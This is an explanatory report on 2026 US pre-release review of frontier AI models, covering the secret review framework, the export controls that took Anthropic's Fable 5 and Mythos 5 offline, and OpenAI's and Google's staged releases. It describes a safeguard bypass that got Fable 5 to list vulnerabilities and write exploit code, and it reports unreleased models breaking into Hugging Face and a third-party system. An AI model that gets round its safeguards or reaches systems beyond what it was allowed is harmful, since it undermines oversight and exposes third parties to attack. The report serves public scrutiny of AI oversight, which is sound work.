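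Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who described the meetings to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. It apparently does not clearly define which capabilities are state of the art or which risks qualify. The classified benchmark may partly define them, but a company that has not seen it can't check. The state of the art also changes with each new release, so officials would have to decide which date to judge a model by.

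During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", which Nolan took to mean the developer's own staff. If he is right, a company that had started using a new model in its own research might have to stop for up to a month. The review would also cover companies' internal use of unreleased models, which Nolan pointed out many proposals for governing AI have overlooked. An unreleased OpenAI model had recently been involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

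Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This should make the results more relevant to what customers get, but it leaves developers little time to fix a problem without postponing the launch. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. The order requires rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of insider leaks, but the framework's provisions on these points are unknown, as are the identities of the trusted partners. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

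### Open-weight developers

The order makes no exception for models whose weights are public, but by all accounts the framework does. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The exception is odd from the standpoint of risk, since nobody can recall published weights. The practical explanation is that a voluntary scheme works only on companies that care about the US government's goodwill. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. That explains why the scheme can't reach Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, but not why an American company that planned to publish an equally capable model should escape review.

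Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal article *SCOOP* that on 4 August officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework.

It is harder to establish which open-source developers officials left out of the discussions. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration generally excluded smaller and open-source companies, but named none. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all support open-weight models and attended on 4 August, so the administration did not exclude every company that supports them. Reflection AI attended the May briefing and is missing from the published lists of August participants, but those lists are incomplete. The available reporting is better evidence that officials excluded smaller companies than that they excluded open-source ones, because the open-weight supporters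 known to have attended are some of the largest companies in the industry.

Exclusion from the framework could help or hurt open-weight developers. They avoid a review that might delay a launch, but some of them told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights also did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, which left them without a clear way to get that approval or explain to customers why they lacked it.

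### The dispute over secrecy

Pressure to publish began before the August meeting, when five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking what standards it used to evaluate models and on what basis it had restricted Anthropic's. Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that the senators complained the administration's approach lacked clarity. After the meeting, Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, told Nolan that oversight belonged in a civilian agency where people could see and question it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted that the result would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules.

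Twenty-eight organisations sent Trump a letter on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. These groups disagree about how much regulation AI needs, so a shared wish for stricter or looser rules can't explain why they all want the framework published.

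On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed requests with four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued, and on 1 September it asked a federal court in Washington to order the release of all non-exempt records by the end of that month. The Information later reported that officials had declined to give the group key documents.

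The government has offered little public defence of keeping the framework private. Its strongest argument is that the order classifies the benchmarking process and does not require anyone to publish the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration was not going to "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. TechRadar reported that the White House also defended the need to protect some aspects of the evaluation. If the framework were published, developers could train for the test, and thieves could use details of where the government keeps unreleased models.

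Those reasons don't apply to the whole document. Knowing how officials choose trusted partners, how long a review lasts or whom to contact about a mistake wouldn't help anyone cheat on a hacking test. Protect Democracy argues that the order treats only the benchmark as classified, and that officials would not have shown a classified framework to private companies. The second point is weaker, since a government can share sensitive material in confidence without making it fit for publication. But the official's remark to Axios implied that at least some of the framework was unclassified. In its letter, the coalition accepts that the government may withhold some portions, and asks for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The disagreement is therefore about whether to publish an edited version, and the White House has given no detailed public reason for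 withholding one.

Secrecy also extends beyond the framework. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June that officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July, but outsiders had less evidence for judging whether the government treated American developers alike.

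The coalition's main argument about competition is that rules known only to the largest companies may entrench them. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, calls this an incumbent advantage. A company that has read the framework can build the secure storage and access logs in advance and plan its launch date around the review. One that hasn't may discover these requirements only when its model is nearly ready. It must also decide whether to join before it knows the terms, as Semafor noted, and joining means handing over its most valuable product.

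There is limited evidence that this has already happened. Neither the coalition nor Gold identified a company that had lost customers or postponed a launch because it had not seen the rules. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework anyway, and the order lets any developer ask whether its model qualifies. The danger is greatest for a company about to catch up with the leaders. Its next model may cross the threshold, but the company may have seemed too minor to invite in August.

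Other critics worry less about large companies than about the president's discretion. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the example of a president who grants early access to his own party's national committee and denies it to the other party's. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but argues that outsiders could not tell because the list of trusted partners is secret. The think tank also calls the framework voluntary in name only, citing the June export controls. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly argued that a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk.

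These arguments depend heavily on how one interprets the action against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate. Publishing the framework would not settle that question, but it would show whether the framework itself includes any penalty for refusal. Americans for Responsible Innovation drew a comparison to banking, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. The comparison supports publishing the framework more than publishing the benchmark, since bank regulators publish their rules but can keep details of individual examinations confidential.

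The framework was still unpublished when CBS News checked on 10 September and when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reviewed what remained unknown on 13 October. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, listed whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments as an open question. No published version had come to light by early December.

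The administration has added to its policy while keeping the voluntary approach. On 29 September it issued another executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). The next day, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which centres on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Five of the six companies had also attended the August briefing.

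## Why did the US government force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreign nationals use its two newest models. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and they believed Anthropic was unwilling to fix the problem. They also feared that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and denies refusing to fix it. Most of the evidence that could settle the dispute is secret, and many accounts of the decisive hours come from unnamed people on either side.

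### The launch and Amazon's report

Officials were already uneasy about who was using Anthropic's models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 12 American launch partners in April and then to about 40 more US companies. The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. According to a Washington Post report summarised in the paper, Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Some news outlets named a company, which has denied any such ties.

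Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this a couple of weeks before it imposed them. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the telecommunications firm without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The government was therefore already considering export controls when it received Amazon's findings.

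Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that Fable 5 would pass requests on some risky topics to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and that the company expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, which lacked some of these safeguards, went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that the government explicitly approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports a weaker claim from a source close to the company, that Anthropic had given notice several times and the government had not objected. Nobody has published a record of the approval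 or the notices.

Officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June executive order. The Fox Business article *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had made clear that this release would be the order's first test case. But the order was a week old when Fable 5 came out, and officials did not finish the framework for carrying it out until August, so it is hard to identify a term that Anthropic could have broken.

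Within about two days of the launch, Amazon researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, according to two sources familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. The officials encouraged Jassy to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models were a concern.

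*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who gave another account of Amazon's involvement, saying that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model. Amazon has said only that governments often consult it about security risks. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business reported that five other companies had found the workaround, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

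### The ultimatum and the letter

Government and Anthropic sources disagree about how much warning the company got on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that on a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The sources also disagree about whether officials could reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An official told Fox Business that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

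Amodei spoke to senior officials that day and argued that the bypass was narrow. Bessent replied that Amodei was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report cited by Nolan. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Trump approved the restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the 90-minute deadline had passed. Software developer Simon Willison was running a script that messaged Fable 5 about every minute, and it logged the first failure at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026). Developers found that automated tasks had stopped partway through, and companies hurried to substitute rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return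 soon* (2026).

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Reuters obtained Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, and Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) carries the Reuters account. Lutnick required a licence to export the models to any country or transfer them to a foreign national anywhere, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. The letter did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans' access.

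Under US law, a company can export controlled technology without sending anything abroad, because sharing it with a foreigner on American soil also counts. This is known as a deemed export. The Commerce Department applied this rule to people using a model over the internet, and it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of everyone who sent Fable 5 a request, including people in American offices and people using other companies' products built on the model. It had no reliable way to check this in real time, and the letter took effect immediately, so the company switched off both models for everyone and left its others running.

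The letter had the effect of disabling the models worldwide, but it did not order this. Some reports, including one by Tom's Hardware, said the government had. Officials had demanded a worldwide shutdown by phone that afternoon, but it is not known whether they worded the letter to cause one. They could have written a narrower rule from the start, at least for Mythos 5, because Anthropic knew which organisations were using it. Lutnick issued such a rule two weeks later.

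### The government's case

The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had little to gain from exaggerating a flaw in Anthropic's main product. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president, called the source a highly credible partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government.

eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and that the agency concluded users could remove the safeguards. If so, the government had a second technical opinion from an agency with great expertise in hacking. But eWeek's account is second-hand, and the NSA has published nothing to show whether it reproduced Amazon's modest results or got much further.

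Officials also had reason to fear what the models could do without their safeguards. On 11 June, the day before the letter, Senator Mark Warner described a conversation with General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, according to a TechSpot report that draws on The Economist. Warner said Rudd had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. This is a second-hand account of a secret test, but officials with access to the results would have known whether it was accurate.

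Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. From this point of view, it matters little that the first jailbreak produced minor results. Amazon's researchers needed only a couple of days, and hostile governments could put more people on the task for longer. If the US government waited for proof of a more serious jailbreak, that proof might come from an attack. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that jailbreaks exposing more dangerous abilities were imminent.

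Lutnick's letter gave a related reason, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. No public evidence supports the suspicion. But the jailbreak alone cannot explain why the letter covered Mythos 5. Some concern about who had access must also have played a part, because the model's approved users already had fewer safeguards and did not need a jailbreak.

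Finally, officials say Anthropic left them no choice. According to Sacks, they asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and they reluctantly imposed the controls. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic at first denied that the problem was real and refused to do anything about it. Sacks and a White House official denied that the controls were connected to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

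A source close to Anthropic says the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides may disagree less than it seems. Both say that Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious and did not take the models down by the deadline. Officials could reasonably have taken that as a refusal, while Anthropic could reasonably have thought it was asking for evidence. But 90 minutes was very little time to assess an unspecified threat, and too little to design and test a new safeguard. If the Anthropic source is right about the call, only withdrawing the models would have satisfied officials that afternoon.

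### Anthropic's case and its comparison tests

That evening, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It said it had seen no disclosure of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. It added that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything new.

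The statement did not mention that Fable 5 had also written exploit code, a fact Anthropic disclosed on 30 June. The omission made Amazon's finding seem less serious than it was, since a working exploit helps an attacker more than a list of flaws.

By then Anthropic had run the same work on other models. It reported that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It also reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and four older or smaller Anthropic models, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, attackers could still use other models to get everything Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5 after it was withdrawn.

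Anthropic accepts that its safeguards should have blocked the requests, which it calls a borderline case within its classifiers' safety margin. The central factual dispute is over what the workaround exposed. Administration officials told Fox Business that it opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos, while Anthropic maintains that it exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers obtained. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and has read the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic gave her the report, according to CyberScoop. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's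 position, though it is unclear how many had read the report.

The comparison tests are weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. Anthropic ran them itself and did not publish the prompts or how many attempts each model needed. The vulnerabilities were already known, so descriptions of them may have been in the models' training data. Models that do equally well on known flaws may not do equally well on unknown ones, which is where Mythos is supposed to excel. To find out, someone would have to use the same bypass on harder, unfamiliar software and compare Fable 5's results with those of weaker models, and neither side has published such a test.

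Officials also have an answer to the claim that their standard would stop every release. One told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same threat because they did not exceed the level that Mythos had set. By this reasoning, the government acted because the jailbreak was in an exceptionally capable model, and the same jailbreak in GPT-5.5 would not have justified the same response. The rule is coherent, but officials announced it only after applying it and did not explain how they measured the level.

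### How the models came back

Talks started the next day. Quartz (2026) reports that Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross represented the government on Saturday's calls, while co-founder Tom Brown and public policy chief Sarah Heck represented Anthropic. Senior technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, but by Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible at present. If officials did make that demand, they later dropped it.

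The government first eased the restrictions on 26 June. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline. According to Axios, other agencies were satisfied, but the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve its return.

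On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. The announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a BIS evaluation of the diversion risk that the models "now" presented. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, more than two weeks after withdrawing it. The model had been on the market for three days before the withdrawal.

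The licence requirement ended on 30 June, but not all former users of Mythos 5, the stronger model, regained access immediately. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for other American and international partners, so in practice the government kept a say in who could use it.

Anthropic's main technical concession was a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. CyberScoop reported 99.9%, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a figure that precise. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic's figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist others.

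The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but didn't say how many more. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked ordinary defensive work. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had said could find the same vulnerabilities. The fix may therefore have done little to keep information about those vulnerabilities from attackers, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the requests. It makes more sense as protection against someone using the technique to reach Fable 5's stronger abilities.

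CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but the public has only Anthropic's account of their opinion. If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the government restricted the model. This does not necessarily contradict the NSA's reported conclusion, because strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

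Anthropic also made commitments that went well beyond the jailbreak. It promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its technical staff will work alongside the government evaluators. Anthropic also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and show them its threat intelligence reports before publication. It will provide dedicated research teams and computing power for government testing.

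Anthropic described these as partly a continuation of existing work. It did not say how early the access would be or what would happen if evaluators objected to a release. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but gave no details.

### The testimony to Congress and the missing evidence

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place before the June letter and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter.

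The Treasury and the White House also took part in the calls, and the NSA reportedly checked Amazon's findings. But there was no formal review, which would have required the departments to examine the proposal and would have created a record of any objections. The government imposed the controls about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Lifting them from Fable 5 took 18 days and, according to Axios, required several agencies to agree.

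Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and attributed it to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. It is unclear from that answer whether CAISI examined the jailbreak before the letter was sent. The government had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so Kessler may have meant those results.

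Kessler also said companies now know that BIS has tools to limit the spread of models if they do not follow the pathway in the June order. This is the clearest official statement that the government might use export controls against a company that stays out of the voluntary scheme.

The Commerce Department has not published the evaluation that Kessler described, and the public has seen neither Amazon's full report nor the NSA's reported findings. The government has not explained what evidence led it to suspect a China-linked group, whether it asked Amazon to test Fable 5, or what the other companies that called had found. It also has not stated the criteria it used to decide that the models could return.

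Four members of the House, two from each party, had asked Lutnick for much of this while Fable 5 was still offline. In a letter dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the decision, the names of the people who had prepared them, and the date officials first told Anthropic of their concerns. They also asked whether other developers' publicly available models had the same capability, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

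## Were OpenAI and other developers reviewed in the same way?

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of organisations because the White House had asked it to. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concludes from this that the whole industry faced a new policy and that Anthropic had not been singled out. However, Anthropic had received a binding letter, while OpenAI received only a request. The request also came before launch, so no customer lost a model already in use. Much less is known about other developers.

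### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic, and that officials had been able to preview what the model could do. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

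The source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that they were doing the same with other models that capable. OpenAI's tests support the comparison. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Sol, the strongest of the three models, scored 73.5% on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitBench, against 74.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI used its own method to run the benchmark and gave Mythos Preview 57.2%, so Sol's score can't be compared with CAISI's figures for other models.

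OpenAI nevertheless rated Sol below "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in tests on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, and on Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of exploits but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own.

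That finding reveals little about what skilled people could do with the model's help. In August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a variant for security researchers. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had used it to find two flaws in Chrome that an attacker could combine to escape the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer.

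The limited release also covered two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with that of GPT-5.5, which was already on the market, so holding Terra back may have done little for security. However, OpenAI treated all three models as "High", one level below "Critical", for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. It is not clear whether officials asked for limits on all three or OpenAI chose to launch them together.

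Accounts of how customers were chosen differ in emphasis. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first, and that OpenAI described the process as sending names and getting feedback. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, said officials were approving access customer by customer. No report mentions officials turning down an organisation, so it is hard to tell whether their feedback amounted to a veto.

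The first group numbered about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and OpenAI did not disclose their names. The total may have been higher, because The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, while OpenAI said it was offering the models through its own programming interface and its coding tool, Codex. On the same day, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and federal agencies, so for a short time Anthropic's most powerful model probably had more approved users than OpenAI's.

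OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it publicly. It said that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from customers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It said it had agreed because this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. OpenAI evidently thought that refusing would take longer, though it did not say what it expected the government to do if it refused.

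### The disputed green light

On 7 July OpenAI announced that all three models would go on general release on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company the go-ahead after further meetings and testing by CAISI. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions.

A White House official disputed this. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the June order, which says it does not create mandatory licensing.

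The two accounts can be reconciled fairly easily. Nobody has reported that the government cited a law requiring OpenAI to wait, so the official was probably right that the company did not need permission. The source was describing what happened in practice: OpenAI limited its release when officials asked and went ahead after they finished testing. The official's statement does not rule out that someone told OpenAI the government had no further objections. If Lutnick did want every relevant agency to approve the model, at least one cabinet member was thinking in terms of approval. Some later articles, including *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026), also reported that the White House had cleared the launch, but Holmberg was relying on Axios.

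General release came 13 days after the preview began. The request may have caused only part of that delay, because Roytburg and Nolan reported that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before launch. Without the request, OpenAI might still have waited for that testing, or it might have done the testing after a general release on 26 June.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September OpenAI released Astra, which it considered more dangerous than GPT-5.6, and this time no government request to limit the release has come to light. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the benchmark's material in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that ExploitBench also uses. Astra did far better than Sol on this test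 too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built a complete attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

The government reviewed Astra. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed this and called the process productive. He noted that it was voluntary, but "we of course did it." Fortune (2026) reported that the US government was among the small group of testers with full access to Astra's hacking abilities.

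OpenAI said on 7 August that it would work with government agencies to test Astra, and it began the release 27 days later, on 3 September. If the agencies first got the model after the August announcement, they had it before release for less than the 30 days the order allows. Neither OpenAI nor the government has said when the review started or what it found.

OpenAI attributed the delays to its own safety work. It had put off parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards, and had paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI released Astra in stages, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got access first, and paying customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days". The most advanced hacking functions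 remained limited to a small group of testers.

The government asked OpenAI to limit Sol, which the company rated below Critical, but apparently not Astra, which it rated Critical. This could be consistent if officials were judging safeguards as well as capability. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI had also restricted Astra's most dangerous functions itself, which may have left officials with little to ask for. Alternatively, officials may have asked for limits on Astra privately. They have not explained the difference in treatment.

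OpenAI later abandoned a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security issues (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Mills describes this as the company's decision and mentions no government involvement.

### Google's models

Google has said that it gave the government two models early. The first was Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds and fixes software flaws and was announced on 21 July. Forlini reported that Google said the government had the model before its release. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported that initial access was reserved for governments and trusted partners. Google did not publish its criteria for choosing partners or a date for general release.

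The second was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google gave to a group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September. Mills reported that Google was taking part in the government's voluntary pre-release process. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing capabilities at this level safely "requires a phased approach" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced access for developers, businesses and consumers.

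Argon's limited stage therefore lasted 13 days, as long as GPT-5.6's. But OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request, to which it objected, while Google presented the limit as its own choice. Neither Google nor the government has said that officials asked for it. Google had said in May that its next major model would arrive in June, so Argon was also late. Mills links that delay partly to poor morale among Google DeepMind's staff, not to any review.

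On Nolan's reading, the reported limit on employees' access during a review would apply to the developer's own staff. Yet a Google executive told Mills that staff had been using Argon for weeks before the launch, with many relying on it for their hardest coding and research problems. Perhaps the review was short, the limit has exceptions, or it applied only to government employees. If Google's staff could use a model under review and another company's could not, taking part would be a much greater burden for the second company.

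### Developers with no public record of review

No published account describes a government review of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or xAI's Grok 4.8, or of any particular model from Meta or Microsoft. The public information is mostly about these companies' general relationship with the government.

The early access that Anthropic promised after the Fable 5 dispute covers only models that significantly advance the frontier. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a judgement on whether Opus 5.5 does. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on the day OpenAI released Astra. That ban is separate from pre-release review and doesn't show how the government handled Anthropic's later models.

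xAI and Microsoft signed testing agreements with CAISI in May, so the government had a ready way to examine their models. Microsoft was also at the August briefing on the framework. xAI is missing from the lists of briefed companies given by the AI Now Institute and Forlini, though neither list claims to be complete.

Unlike xAI, Meta attended the briefing but has no announced testing agreement with CAISI. There was some reason to test its models. An article posted by Rep. Lieu's office in August said that a Meta model in development had hacked a third party's system. Meta blamed an independent testing company for misconfiguring a test, which let the model reach the internet. The incident is evidence of some hacking ability, but not enough to compare the model with Mythos or GPT-5.6.

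The accord on independent audits that xAI, Meta and four other companies signed in September does not fill these gaps. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that a committee of each company's board is to evaluate the auditors' reports. Auditing a company's controls is different from government testing of a model before release, and a company could honour the whole accord without showing officials anything.

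The government may still have reviewed these developers' models. CAISI does not list the developers whose models it has evaluated, and officials reportedly told it in June to pause its public reports. OpenAI and Google chose to disclose their reviews, but another company might choose not to. Customers would notice if the government forced a widely used model off the market, so the lack of public information is better evidence that this did not happen. It doesn't rule out a private request to postpone a launch.

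Some companies may have stayed out of the process without anyone exempting them. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that companies left out of the briefing might not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. An outsider could not tell such a company from one that officials had decided not to review or had reviewed in secret.

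### Open-weight and foreign models

The framework covers only closed models, according to Axios. The step in the June order of choosing the first outside users together with officials would achieve little for an open model, since anyone could download it a few weeks later.

A Chinese developer has little reason to take part, whether its model is open or closed. It would have to give an unreleased model to a foreign government's security agencies, with no assurance that the model could stay on the American market. Excluding open-weight models therefore matters mostly for American companies.

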